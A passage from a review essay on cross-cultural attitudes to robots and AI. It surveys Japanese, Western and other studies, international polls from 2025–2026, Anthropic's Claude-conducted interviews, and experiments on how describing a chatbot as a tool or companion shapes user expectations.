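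The studies also covered different machines, including Sony's robot dog, a team of rubbish-collecting robots and androids shown in photographs, while some surveys did not specify a robot. These differences may explain why some studies disagree.

The review found the usual contrast between Japan and the West unsatisfactory, and other work supports this view. *Understanding Cultural Preferences for Social Robots* (2021) surveyed 794 people in Germany, Egypt, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. Preferences about robots' roles, abilities and appearance differed between countries with similar cultural backgrounds, as well as between Germans and Arabs. Smith and Mansouri, in *Redefining culture in cultural robotics*, object to treating culture as nationality because this ignores subcultures, hides nuances and leaves out refugees and stateless people. Cross, in *Culture shock in the robot age*, still considers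 cultural attitudes important to whether people embrace a new technology, even if the evidence does not fit strict divisions.

### It depends on the robot

Castelo and Sarvary (2022), in *Cross-Cultural Differences in Comfort with Humanlike Robots*, ran three experiments on Americans and Japanese recruited from online work platforms. In the first two, each person saw one photograph and rated how creeped out, uneasy and unnerved they would feel during an interaction. The researchers reversed the ratings, so 10 means complete comfort. The robots included Jibo and Kuri, home robots that do not look very human, and Nadine, an android with skin and hair, modelled on the scientist who designed her. The second experiment also used a photograph of the scientist, labelled as a human for some participants and as a robot for others.

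| Photograph | Americans | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: Jibo | 7.24 | 6.15 |
| Experiment 1: Kuri | 7.20 | 6.22 |
| Experiment 1: Nadine | 4.87 | 5.47 |
| Experiment 2: Kuri | 6.77 | 6.97 |
| Experiment 2: Nadine | 3.34 | 5.19 |
| Experiment 2: the scientist, labelled as a robot | 4.61 | 5.68 |
| Experiment 2: the scientist, labelled as a human | 8.35 | 7.42 |

Whether Americans or Japanese people seem more comfortable with robots depends on which robot they see in a photograph. Americans were significantly more comfortable than the Japanese with Jibo and Kuri in the first experiment, but much less comfortable with the more humanlike Nadine in the second. The American and Japanese samples were also less alike in the first experiment than in the second, because the Japanese had to answer in English. Castelo and Sarvary conclude that a more human appearance lowers Americans' comfort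 more than Japanese people's. This could explain some of the conflicting results of the early surveys, which often left people to imagine their own robot.

The Japanese preference for the middle of a scale could produce the same pattern. The American averages in the second experiment run from 3.34 to 8.35, and the Japanese from 5.19 to 7.42. The Japanese rated even the photograph labelled as a human lower than the Americans did, though that difference was only marginally significant.

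The third experiment is harder to explain by caution about extreme answers, which can shrink a difference but cannot reverse it. Participants read about Pepper, a humanoid customer service robot, described either with or without the ability to understand and express emotions. Americans were less comfortable with the emotional version (5.86 against 6.78), while the Japanese were more comfortable with it (5.64 against 5.02). However, the Japanese result was only just significant, and only after the researchers allowed for age and gender. The samples also differed, with women making up 80% of the Japanese and 43% of the Americans.

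This experiment is more relevant to companion framing than a general question about liking robots, because noticing feelings distinguishes a companion from an appliance that does its job. The results suggest that a feature meant to make a machine more of a companion may reassure people in one country and put people off in another. But the participants only read about Pepper, and may react differently to meeting it.

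### Sweden and Japan

Koga, Persson and Laaksoharju surveyed people in Sweden and Japan for *A study of individual differences in attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, published in January 2022. They could not afford representative samples, so they examined whether the same beliefs go with the same attitudes in each country instead of comparing the countries' averages. If Japanese attitudes to AI have a uniquely Japanese source, these patterns should differ between the two countries.

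They analysed answers from 1,818 people in Japan and 137 in Sweden to a version of the NARS that asked about AI instead of robots. The patterns were mostly similar in the two countries. People who feared that AI would take their jobs were more negative about using it, with correlations of 0.26 in Japan and 0.32 in Sweden. They also asked what role people wanted AI to have, from tool or machine, through assistant or servant, to friend or partner. In both countries, people who wanted a closer role were less negative, especially about AI having emotions (a correlation of −0.27 in Japan and −0.52 in Sweden). This finding is partly circular, because the questions about emotions include whether one could be friends with an AI that had feelings. Still, it suggests that individuals differ in whether they prefer a companion to a tool, and that this preference is related to attitudes towards AI in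 a similar way in both countries.

Koga and colleagues recruited mainly students and acquaintances interested in AI, and with only 137 Swedes they could easily miss correlations smaller than about 0.2. By their account, one statement in their questionnaire also changed meaning in translation. In the Japanese NARS, it is about feeling displeased at hearing of judgements made by AI or robots. It became an English statement that the word "robots" means nothing to the respondent, and then a Japanese statement that the word "AI" has no meaning. Answers to it bore little relation to answers to the other statements, and the researchers dropped it.

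### Religion

Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Differences in People’s Reactions and Applications of Robots*, argue that Asians are generally more accepting of machines than Westerners, though they grant that comparisons have produced mixed results. They offer religion, history and exposure as explanations, but acknowledge that most of their proposed mechanisms are untested.

Their religious explanation contrasts the familiar argument about Shinto and Buddhism with Christian tradition. Medieval Christianity ranked everything in a "great chain of being", from rocks through plants, animals, humans and angels to God. *Anthropocentrism*, a secular descendant of that ranking, is the view that only humans have value in themselves and everything else matters for its use to them. Yam and colleagues argue that people who draw such a sharp line between humans and everything else will treat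 machines as outsiders and feel threatened when machines become capable, because they stand to lose both their jobs and their special place.

If this is right, animists should feel more warmly towards machines than others in their country, and anthropocentric people less warmly. The gap between countries should also narrow once researchers control for these beliefs. Koga and colleagues found little support for the first prediction. They asked people in Japan and Sweden which things were alive, from cats and trees to mountains, cars and phones. About 44% of the Japanese and 26% of the Swedes said that natural phenomena or artefacts were alive. In Japan, those people were very slightly more negative about using AI and very slightly less negative about AI with emotions. In Sweden, the belief made no detectable difference.

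Asking directly about robots gives a somewhat stronger result. Castelo and Sarvary asked participants to rate how far robots have a soul, on an eleven-point scale from "not at all" to "completely". The Japanese averaged 2.93 and the Americans 0.71. Among Japanese people who read about the emotional Pepper, those who ascribed more mind, soul and consciousness to robots were more comfortable with it, with a correlation of 0.25, compared with 0.08 among Americans. In the second experiment, people who saw robots as more lifelike were also more comfortable with them, but this did not account for the whole gap between the countries, because Americans remained less comfortable even after the researchers controlled for it. Seeing robots as lifelike may not come from religion, since it can also come from the stories people grew up with.

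### Moral care for robots

The largest test of the religious explanation measured how wrong people think it is to mistreat a robot. When Boston Dynamics published a video in 2015 of its staff kicking a robot dog to show how well it kept its balance, some viewers condemned the kicking and others ridiculed those who did. Ikari, Sato and colleagues surveyed 1,802 Americans and 1,979 Japanese for *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots*. They showed everyone pictures of the same three humanoids, including HRP-2, so that people would have similar machines in mind. Participants then rated 13 scenes in which someone hurts or insults a robot, such as firing a pellet gun at one in the woods, from "completely acceptable" to "completely unacceptable". The researchers call the average score *moral care for robots*. They registered their hypotheses in advance but later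 changed parts of the analysis.

Moral care was higher in Japan by *d* = 0.54, a moderate gap, with answers overlapping by 79%. But the result comes from thousands of people of varied ages and education and is more reliable than any of the early comparisons.

Ikari and colleagues then looked for the reason. To measure animism, they asked about habits such as feeling attached to things as one does to people, or feeling that a handmade object acquires part of its maker's soul. They combined this with a measure of *anthropomorphism*, attributing human traits to nonhuman things, which also matters in research on bonds with chatbots. The results below are standardised coefficients. Each is the change in moral care, in standard deviations, when the trait rises by one standard deviation and the other factors stay the same.

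| Trait | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Religious belief | −0.07 | +0.08 |
| Animism (with anthropomorphism) | −0.06 | +0.19 |
| Anthropocentrism | −0.22 | about −0.06 |

The last Japanese figure is probably −0.06, although Ikari and colleagues print it as +0.06. They describe the effect as negative, and −0.06 fits the difference they report between the two countries, 0.17, much better.

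More animistic people showed more moral care for robots in Japan, as the religious explanation predicts, but very slightly less in the United States. Ikari and colleagues suggest that a robot that seems close to human is unsettling where people prefer a clear boundary between humans and machines. The effect of anthropocentrism was clearest in the United States, where people who believed most strongly in human supremacy were least troubled by the mistreatment of robots. Once the researchers included animism and anthropocentrism in the analysis, religious belief no longer predicted moral care for robots, which fits the idea that religion affects attitudes to robots through these values.

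These traits explain differences among people within each country better than the gap between the countries. Americans and Japanese did not differ on average in animistic habits or anthropomorphism. A trait equally common in both countries cannot by itself make one more caring, although it can have more effect in one than in the other. The researchers had left out the part of the animism scale about divinity in nature because it was too close to Shinto. That made the comparison fairer, but it may have removed the belief on which the Japanese differ.

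Ikari and colleagues call Americans' higher anthropocentrism the main driver of the cultural difference, but a rough calculation from their figures suggests that it explains only a small part of it. Americans scored about *d* = 0.34 higher on anthropocentrism. Multiplying that by the American coefficient of 0.22 gives 0.07, about a seventh of the cultural gap of 0.54. Using the smaller Japanese coefficient would make the share smaller still. The researchers suggest that perceived cuteness may also matter in Japan.

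Caring about how a robot is treated is also different from seeing it as a companion. People may object to shooting at a robot because it is a friend, because it belongs to someone, or because they dislike cruelty even when it has no victim. Ikari and colleagues did not ask about the mistreatment of people or ordinary objects, so their results may only show that the Japanese are stricter about mistreatment in general. The researchers accounted for empathy, which reduces this worry but does not remove it.

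In other studies, the robot makes the moral choice. Ikari and colleagues cite Komatsu's 2016 finding that Japanese participants, unlike Westerners in similar studies, did not favour robots that sacrifice a few people to save many. Castelo and Sarvary cite a 2021 study by Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, in which Japanese participants were more willing than Americans to let robots intervene in moral dilemmas. Whether people object to harming robots apparently does not determine how much they will let robots decide.

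### History

Yam and colleagues consider history alongside religion. They argue that early societies in both East and West were probably animist and that their traditions diverged over the last 3,000 years. They add that a region's past can still affect how people think, even where belief has faded. As an example, they cite a 2014 study by Talhelm and colleagues, which found that people from rice-growing parts of China think more holistically than people from wheat-growing parts. Rice farming traditionally required more cooperation between neighbours, and the difference persists today.

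If present belief matters, devout and secular people in the same country should differ, but if inherited habit matters, they may not, because everyone grows up with it. Yam and colleagues note that more than 80% of Japanese people take part in some Shinto practices, but this doesn't show what they believe. In Ikari and colleagues' Japanese sample, religious belief and visits to religious places were barely related (a correlation of 0.15, against 0.43 in the United States), and people who visited often were hardly more animistic. Many go to shrines for sightseeing or to pray for their families.

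A weakness of the historical explanation is that almost any finding about belief is consistent with it. To test it, researchers would need to compare places with different pasts but the same government, schools and television, as the Chinese study of rice and wheat did. Yam and colleagues cite no such study of attitudes to robots. Researchers could also compare people raised in Japan with people of Japanese descent raised elsewhere.

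The relevant history may also be much more recent. Ikari and colleagues consider Šabanović's argument that government and industry promoted the image of a robot-loving Japan. They think it could explain the higher moral care there, though not the effect of anthropocentrism in the United States. If promotion is the cause, Japanese people who grew up after the 1960s should differ from their elders, whereas a cause thousands of years old should leave the generations much the same. Studies that recruit mostly students can't test this because they include too few older people.

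### Exposure

The third explanation is that people in Asia encounter more robots, in stories and in life. It is the easiest to test because researchers can change a person's exposure to robots but not their religion or ancestry.

The media version rests on the contrast between Astro Boy and *The Terminator*, to which Yam and colleagues add Doraemon, a robotic cat who helps a boy out of trouble. They also cite a comparison that found Chinese and Japanese newspapers covered social robots less negatively than American ones. But Koga and colleagues found that people who thought popular culture portrayed AI favourably were hardly more positive about AI themselves, in either Japan or Sweden. Popular culture could still affect attitudes across a whole country, since comparing its citizens with one another will reveal little if nearly all of them know the same stories. To test this, researchers would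 have to compare generations, or show people different films and measure their attitudes afterwards.

It isn't clear that the Japanese have more real-life contact with robots. In MacDorman's survey, professors in Osaka reported more experience with robots than those in Indiana. Yam and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Haring and colleagues in which the Japanese had seen more robots in the media than Europeans but had met fewer in person. Ikari and colleagues found no difference between Japan and the United States in exposure to robots and robot-related media. They suggest that the countries may have become more alike since MacDorman's survey, or that the Japanese do not count characters like Doraemon as robots. In Castelo and Sarvary's second experiment, Americans reported seeing robots in the news more often than the Japanese did.

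Within countries, people with more contact with robots or AI are usually a little more positive about them. Yam and colleagues cite research in which Japanese students who had seen a real robot had less negative attitudes than those who had not. In Koga and colleagues' survey, Japanese people who used AI more often, or knew more about it, were slightly less negative, with correlations between −0.07 and −0.19. In Castelo and Sarvary's experiment, familiarity did not predict comfort after the researchers controlled for perceived lifelikeness and the other factors. As with the Aibo fans, people may have liked the technology before they had contact with it.

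Contact with robots can also disappoint people. Diana and colleagues describe an *expectation gap*, in which people assume that a machine can do more than it can, and lose trust when they find out. A human appearance makes this worse because it leads people to expect human abilities. If so, the effect of exposure should depend on what people expected and how well the robot performed. People who expected little of a robot that works well should come to like it more, while people who expected Astro Boy and got a machine that misunderstands them should like it less. Counting how many robots someone has met would not capture this, so Yam and colleagues call for studies of the quality of contact as well as the amount.

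Researchers have used exposure to robots to explain opposite findings. Bartneck and colleagues suggested that experience with robots made the Japanese more aware of their shortcomings, and therefore more worried. When Diana and colleagues found the Japanese less negative than the Dutch, they suggested that long exposure might also explain this, since it can make people critical of robots but also make robots seem a natural part of society. Both effects may be real, but an explanation that fits either result could not have predicted which would occur. A fair test would measure people's expectations and attitudes, assign them at random to weeks with a reliable robot, a faulty one or none, and then measure their attitudes again. If the same treatment had the same effect in Japan and the Netherlands, any remaining gap between the two countries would need another explanation.

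## What polls and interviews show about each region's fears, 2022 to 2026

The robot studies mostly covered machines that people had only imagined or seen in pictures. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, pollsters could ask about a form of AI that many people had used, and they now poll 25 or 30 countries at a time. National polls also reach pensioners and farmers, whom the studies of students and professors missed. But pollsters usually ask whether people feel excited or worried about AI, and the answers, like warmth towards robots, reveal little about whether people see it as a tool or a companion.

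### Japan next to Germany

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports on surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Pew questioned 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and 5,023 Americans that June, using samples meant to represent each country's adults. The surveys did not cover China. Pew asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both, and whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively.

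| Country | Mainly concerned | Equally concerned and excited | Mainly excited | No answer | Trust own country to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 2% | 44% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% | 1% | 37% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 5% | 36% |
| Britain | 39% | 46% | 13% | 2% | 57% |
| France | 35% | 49% | 15% | 1% | 47% |
| Indonesia | 32% | 49% | 14% | 5% | 74% |
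| Sweden | 31% | 45% | 22% | 2% | 55% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 1% | 70% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 1% | 41% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% | 89% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 1% | 55% |

Japan and Germany were within two percentage points of each other on all three answers about concern and excitement. Japan was much less concerned than the United States, as the old contrast predicts, but so was Germany. South Korea's answers differed more from Japan's than Germany's did. South Korea and Israel were the only countries where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned.

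The Japanese tendency to choose the midpoint of a scale could be affecting these results, since "equally concerned and excited" is a midpoint. Among people who took a side, 64% in Japan were mainly concerned, compared with 63% in Germany, 83% in the United States and 42% in South Korea. The ranking stays the same, though this comparison excludes more than half of the Japanese answers.

Indians are probably more concerned about AI than Pew's poll suggests. A quarter of them gave no answer, and only 14% had heard a lot about AI, compared with 53% in Japan. Among Indians who did answer, 26% were mainly concerned, close to the Japanese figure. Pew also polled the Japanese by telephone and Indians face to face, while Americans could answer online, where people may admit more worry than they would to an interviewer. Answering online cannot explain all of the American concern, because Italians answered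 by telephone and were just as concerned.

In Japan, 14% of people under 35 were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 38% of those aged 50 and over. In the United States the figures were 47% and 54%. The gap between the two countries was 33 points among the young and 16 among the old, so a study of students would find a contrast about twice as wide as a study of people aged 50 and over. The difference between Japanese generations also counts against explanations that rely only on ancient tradition, although older people were more concerned in most of the countries, and the age gap was just as wide in Italy.

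### East and West, or rich and poor

If the contrast between East and West is actually one between poorer and richer countries, concern should rise with national income. Poushter and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between a country's income per head and the share of its people who had heard a lot about AI. Concern follows income much less closely. By the World Bank's definitions, 16 of the 25 countries are high-income and nine are middle-income. The table below gives simple averages of the national figures, first among everyone surveyed and then among those who answered.

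| Group of countries | Number | Mainly concerned | Mainly concerned, among those who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 16 | 36% | 37% |
| Middle-income | 9 | 32% | 35% |
| Europe, North America and Australia | 13 | 40% | 41% |
| Latin America, including Mexico | 3 | 41% | 43% |
| Africa and the Middle East | 5 | 26% | 31% |
| Japan, South Korea, India and Indonesia | 4 | 24% | 26% |

Region predicts concern better than income does. The four Asian countries average 16 points below the Western ones, while high-income and middle-income countries differ by only four points, or two if people who gave no answer are excluded. But "East against West" describes the regional pattern poorly. Kenyans, Nigerians and Turks were about as unconcerned as the Japanese, though Shinto and Astro Boy, which are used to explain Japanese attitudes, are not used to explain theirs. The West and Latin America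 are more unusual for their high concern than Asia is for its low concern. Within the West, Germany and the United States are 21 points apart, more than the average gap between the West and Asia.

People in the Asian countries were only slightly more excited about AI. On average, 17% were mainly excited, compared with 15% in the West. The share who were mainly concerned was 16 points lower in the Asian countries. The middle answer accounts for about half of that difference, since 51% chose it in the Asian countries and 43% in the Western ones. Most of the rest came from people who gave no answer, 8% in the Asian countries and 2% in the West, mainly because so many Indians did not answer. Tezuka's "quiet acceptance" would fit the larger middle group better than love would, but indecision would also fit.

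The share of Americans mainly concerned about AI has also risen quickly, from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). That 15-point rise is about the size of the gap between the Asian and Western averages. Cultural traditions do not change that fast, so the rise probably has other causes, perhaps news coverage, layoffs or people's own experience of chatbots. Those causes could also be stronger in one country than in another at any given time.

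*Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* describes the 2025 round of a yearly poll in 30 countries by Ipsos, a market research company. On average, 52% of people were excited about products and services that use AI, and 53% said that AI made them nervous. These were separate questions, so the same person could agree with both. Ipsos suggests that excitement is tied to economic outlook, which is not the same as income. People in a middle-income country may expect AI to bring them business, while people in a rich one expect it to take their jobs.

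Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) compiles the Ipsos and Pew results with others, including a global survey of trust by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that Southeast Asian countries are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it, and that North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a summary of the same work, supports this with the finding that more than 80% of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore say AI will profoundly change their lives within three to five years, though people can expect such a change without welcoming it. Singapore is much richer than Indonesia, so this is another case where neighbours agree despite different incomes.

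The polls also disagree about Indonesia. It is among the most optimistic countries in the Ipsos data, yet in Pew's survey only 14% of Indonesians were mainly excited, slightly below the middle of the 25 countries. Much of the disagreement probably comes from who answered. Ipsos polls people online, and its Indonesian panel is more urban and better educated than the population, while Pew interviewed people there in person. Poushter and colleagues found that people who are online almost constantly are more likely than others to be excited about AI. An online poll therefore overstates enthusiasm in Indonesia but would not in Sweden, where nearly everyone is online.

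Differences between people within a country may matter more than nationality. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite research in which men, younger people and the better educated were more positive about AI, while national cultural traits played a secondary role. They also cite a study by Gillespie and colleagues, who found that trust in AI depended more on whether people saw adequate institutional safeguards, what benefits and risks they perceived, and how well they understood the technology.

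### Interviews conducted by Claude

Polls like these are better at measuring how much people worry than what they worry about. *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, covers what people hope for and fear. Anthropic, the American company that makes the chatbot Claude, invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed during one week in December 2025, and 80,508 people from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages.

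A version of Claude conducted the interviews. It asked each person what they would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had ever taken a step towards that vision, and whether AI could develop in ways contrary to that vision or the person's values. Claude adapted its follow-up questions to the answers. Other copies of Claude then sorted the transcripts, recording each person's main hope and every fear they mentioned, and rated their overall feeling about AI from 1 to 7.

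Claude rated 67% of interviewees as positive (5 or higher), and at least 60% in every country. Anthropic labels the remainder "negative", although it seems to include people whom Claude rated as neutral. That remainder was 35.6% in Western Europe, 34.5% in both East Asia and North America, 30.8% in South Asia, 28.3% in Southeast Asia, 26.3% in Latin America and 24.2% in sub-Saharan Africa. In these interviews, income predicts sentiment better than the division between East and West does, since East Asians responded more like North Americans and Western Europeans than like other Asians.

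This is nearly the reverse of Pew's survey, where South Koreans were the least concerned and Brazilians among the most. Latin American Claude users were among the most positive people Claude interviewed. The most likely reason for the difference is again who took part. In countries where few people use Claude, those who do are probably unusually enthusiastic, as Anthropic acknowledges. Pew's samples are a better guide to how whole countries feel. The interviews are better evidence about people who already use AI, who are also the ones who could become dependent on it or act on its mistakes.

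Economic circumstances explain some of the regional pattern. Fear for jobs and the economy was the strongest predictor of how a person felt about AI. About 25% of North American and 22% of East Asian interviewees named this fear, compared with 18% of sub-Saharan Africans. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), which draws on the same interviews, reports that people worried more about losing their jobs to AI if they were early in their careers or in occupations more exposed to it. A region with many programmers and office workers will therefore have more worried Claude users, regardless of its traditions.

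### Which fears people named, and where

Interviewees named 2.3 fears on average. The most common was unreliability (27%), followed by jobs and the economy (22%) and the loss of human autonomy (22%). These three led in nearly every region. The regional differences that Anthropic emphasises are among the less common fears.

| Fear | All interviewees | East Asia | Regions with a notably high share |
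|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps in governance, such as missing laws or unclear liability | 15% | 12% | Oceania 19%, North America 18% |
| Surveillance and loss of privacy | 13% | 7% | Western Europe 17% |
| Cognitive atrophy, the decline of one's own thinking | 16% | 18% | |
| Loss of meaning or of creative work | 12% | 13% | |

Anthropic concludes that the West worries about who owns and controls AI, while East Asia worries more about what using it does to a person. That would fit a contrast between seeing AI as a powerful tool and seeing it as a companion, but the first half of the conclusion has stronger support than the second. East Asians named governance and surveillance less than people in any other region did, and they named surveillance about half as often as interviewees overall. They named cognitive atrophy and loss of meaning only one or two percentage points more often. About 18% of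 East Asians mentioned cognitive atrophy, for example, compared with 16% of all interviewees. With about 10,000 East Asian interviewees, differences that small can be statistically significant and still be trivial.

The fear of losing autonomy also falls on both sides of the contrast, because Claude put AI that makes decisions without oversight and people who become passive in the same category. A Japanese student in this category felt that Claude, not the student, was drawing the line between them, saying "even what I just said doesn't feel like my own opinion". That worry is about both control and the self. Pollsters rarely ask how much control people want over AI, but researchers have since asked Chinese and American participants directly.

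When asked directly, many Americans also fear becoming cognitively dependent on AI. In Anthropic's (2026) survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025, 56% had this fear, second only to the 64% who feared that AI would cause job losses. No one asked East Asians the same questions, so the survey cannot show which group fears dependency more. It does show that the fear is common in the West, and that the interviews partly reflect which fears come to mind first.

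The concerns people raise unprompted can differ from the views they give when asked directly. In Pew's survey, similar shares of Japanese (41%) and Americans (44%) trusted their own country to regulate AI. Yet East Asian interviewees brought up governance only two-thirds as often as North Americans did. One possible reason is that AI regulation was more often in the news or in political debate in North America. Interviews alone would not distinguish that from a difference in what people fear.

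Part of the regional difference in fears may also reflect a difference in hopes, because Claude asked about hopes first and then about developments that would run contrary to them. A person's fears were therefore likely to mirror the hopes they had just described. East Asians named personal transformation as their main hope more often than people in any other region, at 19% against 14% overall. Someone who wants AI to help them grow is likely to name a fear of declining, while someone who wants AI to run their calendar might think first of who sees the data.

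Machine coding adds some doubt. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale tested a language model on a similar task, sorting people's written wishes for AI by the values they express. The model agreed with a human coder about as well as two humans agreed with each other (0.55 and 0.49, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement). So a machine may be no worse at this than a person, but both make many mistakes. Random mistakes would make regions look more alike than they are. Mistakes that depend on language could create differences where none exist, for example if Claude recognised a complaint about governance more readily in English than in Korean. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale used only English answers, so their test does not show whether mistakes vary by language.

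"East Asia" is a rough category. Anthropic does not offer Claude in mainland China, so its interviews are poor evidence about Chinese people, and the East Asians it quotes by country are Japanese or South Korean. Pew found that those two publics differ by 12 points on concern about AI and by 14 on trust in their own country to regulate it, so an average of the two may not describe either.

### Friends, instruments and fears

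The interviews give better evidence than the polls of how people see AI, because some people described what it was to them. About 11% expressed no concern, and Anthropic reports that these people tended to see AI as a neutral tool, like electricity or the internet, or felt confident that people could solve the problems it caused. Seeing AI as a tool may therefore go with worrying less about it. People without a concern were about twice as common in sub-Saharan Africa (18%), Central Asia and South Asia (17% each) as in North America (8%) and Western Europe (9%). If that link holds, this is the opposite of the pattern expected if Western users were especially likely to see AI as a tool.

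The personal transformation category includes companionship and emotional support, but also goals such as changing a habit or getting fitter, for which a coach or an app would be enough. East Asians' interest in it therefore doesn't necessarily mean they see AI as a companion. Across all regions, 24% of the people in the category wanted a partner in thinking, 21% wanted help with their mental health, and only 5% wanted a romantic connection with AI, or about 550 of all 80,508 participants.

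Interviewees who valued AI for emotional support seem to have been more alert than others to the risk of depending on it. Of all interviewees, 16% described emotional support as a benefit and 12% raised emotional dependence as a harm. If the two were unrelated, about 2% would have mentioned both, but Anthropic found that about 6% did. This implies that roughly 36% of those who valued emotional support also raised dependence, compared with 7% of everyone else.

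The link was tighter among people with direct experience. Hybrid Horizons' *What do you want from AI?*, a newsletter essay that draws on the study's appendix, reports that emotional support and dependence appeared together in first-hand accounts 4.7 times as often as chance would produce. This suggests that people learn the danger from using the product, whatever their country taught them to expect. The order of the questions could again inflate the result, because people who hoped for comfort were then asked what would spoil it. Anthropic replies that an effect of the interview should have appeared equally for all the pairs of hopes and fears, whereas the association was much weaker for some. That argument is reasonable but not decisive, since some hopes bring an opposite fear to mind more easily than others. Comfort suggests dependence more readily than starting a business suggests unemployment.

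Anthropic does not single out emotional dependence or *sycophancy*, a chatbot's habit of agreeing with its user, as a typical fear in any region. Across all interviewees, 11% named each. Seeing AI as a companion should make these two dangers stand out most, but a claim that East Asians guard against them more than Westerners do would need separate evidence.

### A named fear is not yet guarding

When Claude asked people what could go wrong, about 89% named something. Far fewer people count AI among the world's most serious problems. In a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Japan, India and the United States, just over a third ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, which still put it ahead of immigration and energy security (GZERO Media, 2026). Naming a fear when asked is easy, and it is little evidence of whether a person has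 changed what they do.

Some interviewees described precautions. A Brazilian employee took photographs to prove to an AI that it was wrong, and an American complained of having to treat everything a confident but unreliable assistant produced as suspect. Others recognised the danger only afterwards. A South Korean whose friendship was under strain talked to Claude more and more, and had lost the friend by the time they decided this had been a stupid choice. Claude classified the interviewees' hopes, fears and occupations, and whether they had seen a harm or only expected it. It did not classify precautions, so the regional figures do not show how common they were.

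Experience of failure does not by itself put people off. Nearly half of the lawyers had run into unreliable AI output, yet lawyers were also the most likely to report real benefits for their decisions. These findings would fit a lawyer who caught an invented case and now checks every citation, but also one who was caught out once and carried on as before.

Anthropic interviewed only people who had a Claude account in December 2025, so the study also leaves out anyone who feared surveillance or dependence enough to delete their account or never open one. If Western Europeans who worry about privacy are more likely to avoid Claude than East Asians who worry about its effect on their thinking, the interviews understate Western Europeans' fear about privacy.

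## Experiments that describe the same AI in different ways, 2020 to 2026

Surveys cannot show whether people depend on a chatbot because they see it as a friend, or the other way round. Researchers can test this by giving everyone the same AI but telling randomly chosen groups different things about it. Because the groups are random, they should be alike on average in age, experience with AI and everything else. If one group then expects more of the AI, or checks its answers less, the description is the likely cause. Such experiments test the third and fourth links, from framing to expectations and from expectations to behaviour.

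### Metaphors and motives

In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) told Americans they would use a travel-planning chatbot modelled on a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional travel assistant. A fifth group read no description. The characters differ in warmth and competence, which psychologists regard as the two main qualities people judge in one another. Participants then planned a holiday by text. The chatbot was actually one of five customer support workers, who did not know which description each participant had read and so could not treat the groups differently. The researchers excluded 13 people who suspected they were talking to a human, and analysed the answers of 140.

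Before using the chatbot, people rated its likely usability at 2.41 out of 5 when it was described as a toddler or teenager, and 3.10 when it was described as an executive or professional. After using it, they rated the toddler and teenager higher, at 4.02 against 3.58. They were also more willing to keep using a chatbot described as less competent (4.25 against 3.42, *d* of about 0.7). Khadpe and colleagues attribute this to the contrast with expectations, since a toddler that can find flights exceeds them, while a professional that cannot answer a question about luggage disappoints. In a second experiment with 120 people, only the toddler gained clearly. But 80 others who only read the descriptions were more interested in trying the chatbots described as competent.

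People spent about four minutes longer with a chatbot described as warm, and their conversations averaged 101 words instead of 82. The kinds of words they used did not detectably differ.

All four characters are human, so the experiment did not compare a tool with a companion. The researchers also did not record whether participants checked the chatbot's offers. The finding about disappointment may apply only to failures that people can see. The travel chatbot admitted when it did not know something, whereas ChatGPT gave Steven Schwartz invented court decisions that looked real, so no obvious failure contradicted his high expectations of a "super search engine."

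Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, varied the AI's supposed motives instead. They told one group that a mental health chatbot cared about its users, another that it had no motives, and a third that it would try to deceive them. The 310 participants then talked to the chatbot for about half an hour and decided whether they would recommend it to a friend. Half of each group used a chatbot built on GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, and half used a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s.

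*Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, Zewe's MIT News account of the experiment, reports that 88% of the people told that the chatbot was caring believed it, as did 79% of those told that it was neutral, but only 44% of those told that it was manipulative. The people who expected a caring chatbot rated its mental health advice more highly, although the advice came from the same systems. They also wrote more positively, which drew more positive replies, and the difference grew as the conversation went on. The effects were stronger with GPT-3 than with ELIZA. A description can therefore change an AI's replies as well as how people judge it, if the AI is capable enough to respond to the user's tone.

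Reassuring people was easier than making them suspicious. Liu suggests that a warning prompts people to form their own opinion. That would be useful if they then examined the advice more carefully, but the ratings do not show whether they did.

### Machine, tool or companion

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) directly compared the effects of presenting AI as a tool and as a companion. In November 2024, 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of computing watched one of three videos about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, or no video. The videos lasted under five minutes and shared a narrator, an introduction and an account of how the models learn from data. In the remainder, one video presented the models as machines by explaining how they generate text, another presented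 them as tools by describing the tasks they are good for, and the third presented them as social companions with intentions of their own.

Participants then rated how far such models have 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who had watched the companion video averaged 2.76, against 2.40 for everyone else. Judging by the reported margins of error, that is a *d* of roughly 0.4, which means the two groups' ratings overlapped by about 84%. The companion group rated the models higher on thought and feeling, but not on bodily sensations such as tiredness. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the companion video.

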